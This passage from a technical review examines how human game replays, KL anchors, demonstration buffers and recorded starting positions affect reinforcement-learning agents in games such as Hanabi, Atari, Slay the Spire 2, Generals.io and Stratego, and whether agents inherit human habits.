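The researchers then held a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The ranks in the table come from ratings of the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
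| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 6 percentage points, too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more convincing. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as their preferred partner.

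The tournament shows that an agent needs human data to play well with people, but it didn't include DNVI, so it doesn't show that a lasting penalty beats pretraining in that setting. BRBot's good result suggests another approach, since it had no penalty on its own moves and learned human conventions by practising with clones.

### Hanabi partners

Hanabi is a card game in which all players share one score. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The team can score up to 25, but its score drops to zero after three mistakes. Experienced players rely on conventions about what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning.

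Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, wanted agents that could stand in for human partners. They cloned policies from about 148,000 online games and improved them by self-play with a KL(τ, π) penalty. They also trained agents from the same clones without the penalty, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives average scores in the three-player game.

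| Agent | With copies of itself | With the human stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Clone, then self-play without penalty | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Clone, then self-play with penalty | 21.2 | – |

The clone had learned the conventions well enough to help good partners, even though it lost most games without them. Self-play without the penalty destroyed much of that knowledge. However, Dizdarević and colleagues had chosen the training settings for the penalised version, and the collapse in self-play scores didn't occur with some other settings. The stand-ins had also been trained with a penalty for departing from the same clones, which favours agents that stay close to those clones.

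Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested a penalised agent with real people. They started from 240,000 games by players of mixed ability. To get stronger partners that still played like people, they ran piKL search on the clone with λ set around 1, 2, 5 or 10 points. They then trained their agent, piKL3, to play with these partners. In its learning rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest

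Q(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*),

with λ at 0.1. The human term affects which action the agent takes but adds nothing to the return, so its main effect is to break near-ties in favour of what people do. A last round of piKL search during each game catches serious mistakes.

The comparison agent learned to play with the plain clone and had no penalty. With 56 people of all levels, piKL3 averaged 17.2 and the comparison agent 16.7, a difference well within chance. Human experts paired with the same people averaged 14.5. In repeated games with experts, piKL3 averaged 22.2 and the comparison agent 21.2, with perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. Neither difference meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The agents also differed in their training partners and in their use of search, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

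Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with various agents and found that the team's score only weakly predicted which agents the players preferred (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). They couldn't include piKL3 because its developers had not released it.

The anchor also needs enough data. When Dizdarević and colleagues used only 1,858 two-player games, the clone was poor, and the agent penalised for departing from it averaged 12.8 with the stand-ins. An agent that had practised with a clone from the same small dataset averaged 19.4. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games and avoids private codes by starting from the literal meaning of hints, reached 21.0.

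### How much human data an anchor needs

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result in driving, with far less data. Simulated cars trained by self-play on real road layouts, earning +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty was KL(τ, π) with λ = 0.075, and the anchor was a policy cloned from recorded human driving.

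The agents started from random weights, so human driving influenced them only through the penalty, the reverse of using human data only for pretraining. Every version trained for 20 billion steps with the same small entropy bonus, which avoids the main flaw in the Minecraft comparison.

The researchers then placed each agent's car among recorded traffic in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. The table gives results for the best trained policies. Its second column shows how often the clone completed the drive by itself without colliding or leaving the road.

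| Human driving behind the anchor | Clone alone succeeds | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the agent to a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. An imitation-learning system trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The 30-minute clone drove poorly, so the anchor didn't have to be competent to help. The agent learned to drive safely through self-play, and the anchor mainly influenced which of many workable driving styles it adopted. Cars trained without the anchor rushed to their destinations in 38 steps on average, because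 discounting makes an earlier reward worth more. Anchored cars took 64 steps, kept longer distances and gave way more often.

The 10-minute anchor had too little data to reduce collisions overall. At-fault collisions still fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so the agent was in many more crashes that were scored as someone else's fault. Recorded cars can't brake for the agent, and some hit it from behind when it isn't where the original driver was. All the anchors also made the car leave the road more often. If no scene had both a collision and a road departure, the two add up to 3.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of data and 3.3% with none, so 30 minutes of data improved the mix of failures without lowering their total.

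Recorded traffic also gives human-like agents an advantage. The other drivers in each scene were responding to a person, so their recorded paths leave room for a car that moves as that person did. Real drivers would adjust to an agent that behaved differently, which could reduce its collisions or create new ones. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the penalised agents' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, but they still did better than the agents without an anchor.

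## How much practice do replays save, and by which route?

The anchored cars in the driving experiment needed only 30 minutes of human data, but they still practised for 20 billion steps. Other designers use replays mainly to reduce practice, the number of moves an agent has to play. Computation is separate from practice, because a learner can update its network on recorded moves without playing.

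Designers can use replays to save practice by rewarding the agent for following human play, keeping human moves in the training data, or starting practice games from positions that people reached.

### Keeping the recordings in the training data

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, which Ibarz and colleagues later combined with human preferences. The agent chooses moves by their estimated Q-values. Before it starts playing, it makes 750,000 updates on batches of recorded human moves. Once it plays, its own moves join the human ones in the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new moves overwrite the agent's oldest moves but never the human recordings.

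Ordinary Q-learning works badly on recordings alone. People try only a few of the possible actions in each situation, so nothing corrects the network's guesses about the others. If one of those guesses is too high, the learner treats it as a return the agent could really get and passes it back to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues prevent this with a margin loss, which applies only to recorded moves:

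max over *a* of [ Q(*s*, *a*) + *m*(*a*) ] − Q(*s*, *a*_human),

where *m*(*a*) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action.

Suppose a person jumped at a gap, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0, walking left 1.5 and waiting 0.9. The loss adds a margin of 0.8 to the two actions the person didn't take, which raises walking left to 2.3 and waiting to 1.7. The largest value is now 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 2.0, or 0.3. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers the value of walking left until jumping leads by 0.8, when the loss reaches zero. It doesn't change the value of waiting, because jumping already leads it by 1.1. A cloning loss, by contrast, keeps pushing the probability of the human action towards 1.

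The margin loss is an auxiliary target and adds nothing to the reward, but it can still preserve a human mistake. Suppose the human jumped, but practice shows that walking left is worth 2.5 and jumping 2.0. If a squared error pulls each estimate towards its true value and the margin loss has the same weight, the combined loss is lowest when the estimates are 2.0 for walking left and 2.5 for jumping, so the agent will keep jumping.

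The learner adjusts the mix of human and agent moves it trains on. It samples a move more often when it predicts the move's return badly, and a bonus makes recorded human moves more likely to be sampled. If it predicts both kinds perfectly, it is about 16 times as likely to sample a given recorded move as one of the agent's own. If its prediction error is 1 for both, the ratio is only about 1.3. In Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, the learner used the recordings more as training went on, probably because the agent was reaching new screens where the recordings became useful.

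### Results in 42 Atari games

A person played each of 42 Atari games 3 to 12 times, producing 6 to 84 minutes of recordings per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with an agent that only imitated the recordings and with a similar Q-learning agent that had no recordings, training each one four times.

With a few minutes of recorded human play, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than the agent without recordings in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, or at least 16 days of continuous play.

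The advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of training, after 200 million steps. The agent without recordings was ahead in 22 of the 42 games when comparing each agent's best stretch. The table shows some of the largest differences, along with Breakout, where the recordings mattered less.

| Game | Best human recording | Clone | No recordings | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
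| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| Breakout | 79 | 4 | 275 | 308 |
| Gravitar | 13,400 | 248 | 2,796 | 1,685 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent seldom finds points by chance, the agent hardly scored at all unless it used the recordings. In Video Pinball, the agent that used them finished with less than a fifth of the score of the agent that didn't.

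DQfD beat the best human recording it was given in 14 games. This is weak evidence that recordings help an agent surpass people, because the agent trained without them beat the same recordings in 12 games. In many of these, such as Pong and Breakout, the human player was not very good. Hero and James Bond are better evidence, since only DQfD beat the human in those games.

The recordings also didn't always limit the agent to the human's style of play. In Road Runner, agents usually get high scores by exploiting a quirk that people don't use. DQfD's recordings contained only six minutes of ordinary human play, with a best score of 20,200. It led the other agent for 36 million steps, then matched it at around 50,000 points.

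### What saves the practice in DQfD

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert with three other methods that use the same recordings. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with human moves at the start and lets the agent's moves overwrite them. Human Experience Replay keeps the human moves and mixes them into every batch. ADET resembles DQfD but uses a cloning loss instead of the margin loss.

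DQfD did best in both games, and ADET did much better than the two methods without a loss for copying human actions. The agent therefore needed a loss term that favoured the human's actions, as well as human moves and their rewards in its training data.

None of these methods rewards the agent for resembling a person, so DQfD's savings did not come from such a pseudo-reward. The recordings do contain the game's own points, though. DQfD learns from the total reward over ten moves as well as from single moves, which passes the value of later rewards back to earlier moves more quickly. Removing the ten-move estimate hurt early scores nearly as much as removing the margin loss.

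Hester and colleagues argue that the agent must keep using the recordings after pretraining, and they cite the poor results of Replay Buffer Spiking. But that method has no pretraining phase, so its results don't show whether pretraining alone would be enough. The best test would be to pretrain an agent with all of DQfD's losses and then delete the recordings, but they didn't run it.

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Paine, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D3, a later agent that lets the designer set the share of recorded data directly. R2D3 has a memory and learns from short sequences of moves. The researchers tested it on eight tasks in simulated 3D worlds, where agents without recordings could practise for billions of steps without succeeding once. Small shares of human data worked better than large ones, and the best was about one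 recorded sequence in every 256. A few examples were enough to show the agent where the reward was, and with larger shares it trained on less of its own experience.

### Practising from recorded positions

In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea started practice games from positions from human play. This worked better than Human Experience Replay, which they also proposed and which did only slightly better than random play in their tests.

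Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, added an order to the starting positions. Their agent first started near the end of one recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the human's score for the rest of the game, they moved the start back a little, until the agent was starting at the beginning.

A walk along a cliff shows why the order helps. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions 20 times in a row to get any reward, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that starts from the beginning and chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a success takes about two million steps.

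Suppose instead that the agent starts one step from the end, and that one success teaches it the correct action. It needs two attempts on average. It then starts two steps from the end, where it has only one new action to learn, and so on. It learns the whole walk in about 40 attempts and 230 steps. Each extra step in the walk doubles the practice needed if the agent always starts from the beginning, while practice with the backward method grows roughly with the square of the walk's length. Salimans and Chen found the same pattern when they trained real learners on this task.

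A human player recorded about 15 minutes of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that allowed them to rewind the game and correct mistakes. The recording scored 71,500, and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent collected more diamonds than the player had and used a key that the player hadn't known would reappear after a while. The agent's only reward was the game's score, so leaving the player's route carried no penalty.

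The method made the search much easier, but the agent still trained for about 50 billion frames, equivalent to 26 years of play, using 128 graphics processors for two weeks. Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run, so they couldn't measure how reliable the method was. The agent depended heavily on the game responding predictably. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. In Gravitar and Pitfall!, the researchers couldn't find settings that let the agent work back to the beginning.

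The method also needs a game that can load a position from the middle of a recording. A video is not enough for this, although it can supply checkpoint rewards.

### Saving a strategy from being dropped

Starting games from recorded positions can also keep an agent from giving up a strategy too early. In the air-and-ground example, an agent that began by choosing air units in 20% of its games needed about 8.4 million games to play air 200 times. If half of its practice games begin just after a human opening, and 20% of those openings use air, the agent plays air in at least 10% of its games, even if it never chooses air itself. By the same calculation, it then needs about 1,600 games to play air 200 times.

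At that point the agent chooses air in only about 2% of its own openings, but air now wins 70% of the time. If the designer then removes the human positions, the agent needs about 1,300 more games to return to air in half of its openings. It can eventually use air in every game, because no reward or penalty ties it to human play. This assumes that what the agent learns from human air openings also works after its own air openings.

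### Starting positions in games with hidden information

In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) tested recorded starting positions in small two-player games such as three-card Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. They made exploration harder by having the agent walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move. A single wrong step left it too little time to reach the square, and it forfeited the game.

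The recordings were 1,000 games played by a program that walked perfectly but chose its card-game moves at random. Every agent then trained for 16 million steps. The researchers measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against each agent, so lower is better.

In the versions without walking, starting games from recorded positions made no difference. In Goofspiel with 20-step walks, the agent that always started from the beginning stayed at about 6 and learned nothing useful, while agents that started half or all of their games from recorded positions kept improving. Always starting from a recorded position worked best, probably because most games from the beginning ended in a forfeit and the agent learned little from them.

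An agent that practises from recorded positions can also learn the wrong beliefs about what its opponent is hiding. Suppose a poker player can pay 1 for a chance to win 2, and will win only if the opponent is bluffing. If good opponents bluff 20% of the time, paying loses 0.4 on average. If half the recorded positions contain a bluff, paying gains 0.5 on average. An agent that practises only from those positions will learn to pay far too often.

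Lanier and colleagues built a game to provoke this error. When the game involved no walking, ordinary self-play reduced the opponent's possible gain almost to zero, but the possible gain stayed above 0.7 against an agent that always started from recordings. They fixed the problem by starting only half the games from recordings and telling the agent which kind of game it was in. The agent could then learn different beliefs for each kind while using the same skills, such as walking, in both. StarCraft II might need a similar correction because the fog of war hides the opponent's army.

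They didn't compare recorded positions with cloning, and they acknowledge that cloning might also work on such simple grids. They expect recorded positions to have a larger advantage in games with complicated controls and few recordings.

### Human runs in Slay the Spire 2

Slay the Spire 2 has no opposing player, so a recorded position can't misrepresent an opponent's strategy. Chen and colleagues used their reconstructed human fights to train an agent to play the Silent, a character who can win with decks based on poison or shivs (small knife attacks).

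Half of the agent's training data came from human positions. About two thirds of that half was single fights, and the rest came from runs the agent continued to the end from a randomly chosen floor. The researchers favoured fights with cards the agent had rarely played. They began with winning runs in which the player finished with plenty of health, and they stopped using human positions once the agent was strong.

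This agent won 72.7% of its runs, compared with 71.3% for the agent trained without human positions. The 95% confidence intervals are 69.6–75.5% and 68.4–74.0%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The agents' strategies differed more clearly. The agent trained without human positions rarely used shivs. Chen and colleagues think that once it could win with one strategy, the others looked worse because it played them badly. The agent that practised from human positions used both poison and shivs, and took Phantom Blades and Accuracy, two cards that suit a shiv deck, about 30% of the time. It kept this variety after the researchers removed the human data, much as the agent in the air-and-ground example could return to air on its own.

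The result doesn't show whether human positions saved practice. The researchers developed this agent from an earlier version of their system and don't report how long they trained it, so the two agents may have had different amounts of practice. A better-controlled test with another character, the Ironclad, suggests that practice fights matter little late in training, though the fights in that test started from positions the agent itself had reached. After equal further training, the agent won 57.3% of runs with practice fights and 58.1% without them.

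Longer training may improve strength more than human positions did. One of the researchers separately developed an agent for the Silent without human games. It won 79.7% of runs on a newer version of the game, where AlphaDefect's agent won 71.1%. The separately developed agent made about 11 times as many decisions in training, but its network and training system were also different.

The project's only reward based on human play was the temporary one that compared deck sizes, which the researchers gave to the agent for a character called the Defect. They report no test of its effect. They did test a reward for deck value and a bias towards particular deck types, but neither helped. Forcing the agent to build one type of deck lowered its win rate by 6 to 12 percentage points.

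### A football goalkeeper

Practice is slow in a large commercial game. The football game used in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) produces only about 120 training steps per second on a development machine. The researchers trained a goalkeeper for EA SPORTS FC 25 using recordings of the game's existing goalkeeper program, not of people.

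These recordings filled half of each training batch. Every 100,000 steps, the researchers reset the agent's networks to random weights and retrained them on the stored moves before letting the agent play again. Training had several stages of increasing difficulty. After the first reset in each stage, the researchers dropped the old program's moves because they wanted the agent to become better than the program.

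The recordings saved early practice but did not make the finished goalkeeper stronger, since an agent trained without them learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final level. The complete method beat the existing program in less than a day, while a standard learning algorithm took four days to match it. Much of that improvement came from the resets and the larger number of updates per step. In a test of 2,000 shots, the trained goalkeeper succeeded 73.5% of the time and the existing program 65.6%.

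The goalkeeper's human-like style came mainly from a reward function that the researchers designed with a professional goalkeeper. It rewarded saves and good positioning and penalised unnecessary movement. Sestini and colleagues think human match data could bring many advantages, but they don't yet know how to separate players with different styles and learn from them.

An agent's own earlier moves can also reduce the practice needed to correct a weakness. In one study, researchers trained new networks on batches that were half old moves and half moves from a situation the agent handled badly. In the first such situation, the agent's success rate rose from 28% to 78% in 200,000 steps, a third as long as the original training. Its success rate in the main training scenarios fell only from 90% to 88%.

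### Is reward the part that saves practice?

DQfD and the backward method both made learning much faster without rewarding the agent for resembling people. Such a reward therefore isn't needed to save practice, though it might still save more than the other routes. Comparing scores from different papers can't show whether it does. In Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen's agent scored far more than DQfD or the agent with checkpoint rewards, but it also had a recording worth twice as many points as DQfD's best recording and trained for much longer.

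Most of the comparisons within single papers are also unequal in some way.

| Comparison | Equal practice | Equal computation | Same recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD and an agent without recordings | Yes | No, DQfD also had pretraining | No, only DQfD had any |
| DQfD and Human Experience Replay | Yes | No, only DQfD had pretraining | Yes |
| Card games with and without recorded positions | Yes | Yes | No, one agent had none |
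| Slay the Spire 2 with and without human positions | Not reported | Not reported | No, one agent had none |
| Goalkeeper with and without recordings | Yes | About equal | No, one agent had none |

The card-game and goalkeeper experiments are the fairest tests of whether recordings save practice, but their recordings came from programs. Human recordings may save less practice because people play inconsistently, or more because they use a wider range of strategies.

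AlphaStar's simplified experiments come closest to a fair test of rewards based on human replays, because the versions compared had the same replays and trained for the same number of steps. However, most of the gain from lasting human guidance came from the KL penalty, and the experiments didn't test the pseudo-rewards separately from the plans.

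## Does the agent inherit human habits and human limits?

Human replays can reduce the practice an agent needs, but they also pass on the players' habits. Some of these habits are harmless or even useful, while others lose games, and an agent rewarded for following human play may have no incentive to drop them.

### Whose habits the data contains

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy what people did, whether or not it helped them win. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, a browser game in which two players move armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. The researchers began with 347,000 replays, but in many of them neither player was trying to win. Some lasted twenty thousand moves with both sides idle, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026). The most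 common action in this data was to do nothing, so an agent trained on all of it learned to do the same.

The researchers removed very long games, games with an idle player, and games from older versions of Generals.io. They also required each game to have at least one highly rated player. This left 16,320 games, less than 5% of the original collection, but clones trained on them played better than clones trained on larger sets that included weaker players.

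Developers keep changing a game's rules, so an opening that was strong when people recorded it may be weak by the time the agent plays. AlphaStar's replays came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II, while Vinyals and colleagues tested it against people on version 4.9.3. The publisher had also replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the test, so AlphaStar played only on the four that remained. It still reached Grandmaster level, so these changes can't have hurt it much, but a larger update might have.

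An agent that uses replays only for pretraining can drop an outdated opening once it practises on the new version of the game and starts losing. A pseudo-reward based on replays keeps reinforcing that opening until the designer collects new replays, which are scarce just after an update.

### What selecting winners changes

A designer can try to remove bad habits by cloning only the players who won. This weights each choice by its win rate, so it corrects little when win rates are close. Suppose 20% of players use an opening that wins 60% of its games, and the other 80% use one that wins 47.5%. Among the winners, the better opening's share is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 24%, so a clone of the winners will still choose the worse opening about three quarters of the time.

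Keeping only the winners' replays doesn't filter out a mistake that everybody makes, because winners make it as often as losers. A reward inferred from ranked replays has the same weakness, since a mistake that appears in every game can't explain why some games were better than others.

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to imitate human play in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. The networks had 10 million and 75 million parameters and learned from 839,942 replays of ranked matches. The researchers then continued the supervised training, gradually shifting the data towards games won by players at the high rank of Master. The smaller network also learned to imitate the larger one. In 152 games against other programs, the larger network's win rate rose from 45% to 81%, and the smaller one's from 32% to 70%.

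After this training, the smaller network won far more games than the larger one had won before the training. It was slightly worse at predicting the moves of players in general but better at predicting those of strong winners. A clone's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its strength when the players differ in skill.

Selecting winners can't be the only cause of these gains. The networks also trained for longer and at a lower learning rate, and the first stage of this extra training used games by both winners and losers.

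Janati and colleagues' results show no sign that selecting winners leaves a clone with too few examples of how to play from behind. After losing the first life of a match, the smaller network won 7% of the time before the extra training and 41% after it. The larger network's win rate rose from 29% to 53%.

### Habits a designer may want to keep

AlphaStar's controls gave it some abilities that people don't have. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these advantages "because of the human prior". People don't play that way, so the model first trained to imitate human replays had not learned to do so. Later training kept the agent close to that model, which made the matches fairer.

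The evidence for this explanation is a professional player's assessment of AlphaStar's games, not an experiment. An experiment would need an equally strong agent trained without human data, and AlphaStar barely learned to play without it. The researchers also limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds, rather than relying on habits learned from humans to keep it from acting too fast.

Reaction time is a habit that reinforcement learning could easily remove. In a replay, a player responds a fraction of a second after each event, so a clone will tend to respond late too. An agent that sees each frame immediately can then learn that responding sooner wins more often. Janati and colleagues added no delay to Faynt's controls because they wanted the strongest possible agent. A designer who wants human reaction times would be safer building a delay into the controls.

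Human variety can also be worth inheriting. For example, Chen and colleagues' agent kept using shiv decks in Slay the Spire 2 after practising from positions from human games.

### When a pseudo-reward blocks a better move

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, an agent that wins with probability *p* has an average task reward of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.2 to the return.

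Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and departing from the human plan reduces the agent's pseudo-reward by 0.2. A new move that raises the chance of winning by 8 percentage points adds only 0.16 to the expected game reward, so the agent does better by staying with the plan. A move that raises it by 12 points adds 0.24, so it is worth making. In general, a departure that reduces pseudo-reward by *c* is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than *c*/2. If the designer scores a loss as 0 instead, the same pseudo-reward becomes twice as restrictive, and the new move has to add more than 20 points.

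These penalties add up. A new strategy that departs from the plan in five places, at 0.2 each, must raise the chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points to increase the agent's total reward. An agent that wins half its games can't gain that much even if the new strategy never loses. Against weaker opponents, an agent that wins 90% of its games can gain at most 10 points, so no departure with a penalty of 0.2 or more can increase its total reward.

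A pseudo-reward limits only the choices it measures. An agent rewarded for following a human build order can still learn to control its units better than any person, so it can become stronger than the players whose build orders it follows.

### Ways to weaken the limit

The table shows how much a new move must improve the chance of winning under several designs, starting from a cost of 0.2.

| Use of the human plan | Average cost of departing | Increase in chance of winning needed |
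|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward in every game | 0.2 | More than 10 points |
| Pseudo-reward in a quarter of games | 0.05 | More than 2.5 points |
| Pseudo-reward after fading | 0.027 | More than 1.4 points |
| Potential-based reward | 0 | Any increase |
| Pretraining only | 0 | Any increase |

The second row is for an agent that can't tell which games carry the pseudo-reward and so weighs the average penalty. AlphaStar had two types of pseudo-reward, each active in a quarter of games. If the penalty for departing from the human plan were 0.2 under both, the average would be 0.1 and the threshold 5 points. An agent that can tell the games apart can follow the human plan when that earns a reward and play its own best strategy the rest of the time.

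The third row uses the schedule from the Minecraft experiment, in which the penalty's weight fell to about 13.5% of its starting value over 4,000 iterations. Fading the penalty lowers the threshold, but this helps only if the agent still tries the better move. An agent that has made the human choice in nearly every game for thousands of iterations may try other moves too rarely to benefit.

With a potential-based reward, the agent regains by the end of the game whatever reward it lost by departing from human play, because the shaping rewards cancel out, as they did in the treasure game. Departing is therefore worthwhile even if it only slightly increases the chance of winning.

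This guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. The 2025 Generals.io agent had a potential based on its land, soldiers and castles relative to its opponent's. Straka reports that different weights for these three quantities produced visibly different players, although in theory the weights should not affect the best way to play. One player expanded harder and another hoarded its army. A potential based on human play could similarly affect an agent's style.

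### Go and Stratego without human games

The best-known argument for dropping human data comes from Go. AlphaGo's training began with expert games, and the finished program still used a network trained on those games to suggest moves for its search to consider. Human habits therefore influenced its play even after training.

AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. DeepMind (2017) argued that the new method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

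The 100–0 result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network design. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it shared most of the new design but started from human games. However, it also used hand-designed input features, so human games were not the only difference.

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero later overtook it. Because the network only imitated people and never trained by self-play, the result shows that self-play can go further than cloning, but not that starting from a clone does lasting harm.

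Go also makes human examples easier to replace. AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations at every move, then trained its network to predict the moves the search ranked highest. The search acted as an expert that was always slightly better than the network. This works well when both players can see the whole board and the program can simulate any move exactly.

Stratego lacks the first of these advantages. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained the agent Ataraxos entirely by self-play. A second network learned from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which allowed the agent to search during play.

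Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for weaknesses. Training cost only a few thousand dollars, partly because the simulator could process millions of moves per second.

Ataraxos became superhuman at Stratego, a game with a great deal of hidden information, without training on any human games. This doesn't show that human data had been holding earlier agents back, because the most expensive earlier Stratego project also relied on self-play. The improvement over that project must have come from other changes.

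One of these changes dealt with cycling, a problem that human anchors also address. In self-play with hidden information, the agent can abandon one strategy for another and later have to return to it. Sokota and colleagues regularised the policy strongly early in training to keep it from committing too heavily to a few choices, then weakened the regularisation as the updates became smaller. This kept learning stable without reference to how people play.

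### Two Generals.io agents from the same group

Generals.io is a closer comparison, because the same research group built one agent with human replays and another without them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the agent built without replays, first presented in June 2026.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human replays | 16,320 games, for the starting policy | None |
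| Reward | Win or loss, plus a potential for land, army and castles | Win or loss |
| Opponents in training | Three earlier versions of itself | Its current policy |
| Training time | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |
| Simulator speed | About 3,500 turns per second | Up to 42.8 million turns per second |
| Best ladder position | Top 25 | First |

The 2025 agent used replays only for pretraining. After this pretraining, it ranked in roughly the top 150 players on the public ladder. Self-play raised it to about the top 100, but it developed a very aggressive style that good defenders could beat. The potential-based reward and a pool of varied opponents then raised it into the top 25, though it won only about 10% of its games against the five best players.

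Straka and Schmid report that the agent manoeuvred its armies in ways that even the top players didn't, so it had not simply copied people. But it kept much of what it had learned from human games. To save time, its developers froze all but the final layers of the network during self-play, so the frozen layers still processed the board as they had learned to from the replays.

The 2026 agent started from random weights. An untrained agent almost never captures a base on a full-sized map, so it would have had hardly any wins to learn from. The researchers solved this by first placing the two bases only 2 to 6 squares apart, then increasing the distance as the agent improved. Human replays had solved the same problem for the earlier agent.

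The new agent came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is overwhelming, but the second is less certain because it covers only 50 games. Even so, an equal player would do that well only about 3% of the time. The agent also beat its 2025 predecessor 22–1, with the one loss caused by a connection failure.

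### Was human data holding these agents back?

The Generals.io comparison can't show whether an agent inherits human habits and limits, because the researchers changed the network, reward, opponents and simulator along with the human data, and used far more computing power. By Straka's count, the first agent trained on 143 million samples and the second on 260 billion steps, about 1,800 times as many. The researchers did not test whether the new agent would end up weaker if it started from a human clone.

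According to Straka, the first agent needed human games because it had too little experience of its own. The slow simulator produced few wins, and cloning was a way around that. On this view, the agent no longer needed the replays once the simulator could supply enough games, whether or not the human data was harmful.

Tests of other kinds of guidance in the new system fit this explanation. Straka and colleagues trained four agents with the old potential-based reward and four without it. The agents with it led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. In an earlier test, the potential slowed learning from the start, so the early advantage may depend on the details. The researchers also tried keeping the agent close to several hand-written policies, much as a human anchor would, and found no improvement over a plain entropy bonus. None of these policies came from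 human replays, which might have contained more useful strategies.

The new agent had another way to preserve older skills. During training, the researchers kept a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations, and they used this averaged network in real games. They suggest that it retains the ability to play against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. After the first few thousand iterations, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version.

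Such methods are much harder to use in a slow game. The football game in which Sestini and colleagues trained their goalkeeper ran at about 120 steps per second. At that speed, 260 billion steps would take one machine 69 years. A designer could run many copies at once, but each would need its own hardware.

But complex games don't always require human replays. Straka and colleagues point to OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play in Dota 2 without demonstrations. It trained with a detailed hand-designed reward and a pool of past opponents, so people's knowledge of the game still shaped how it learned. The project also simplified some of the game's rules.

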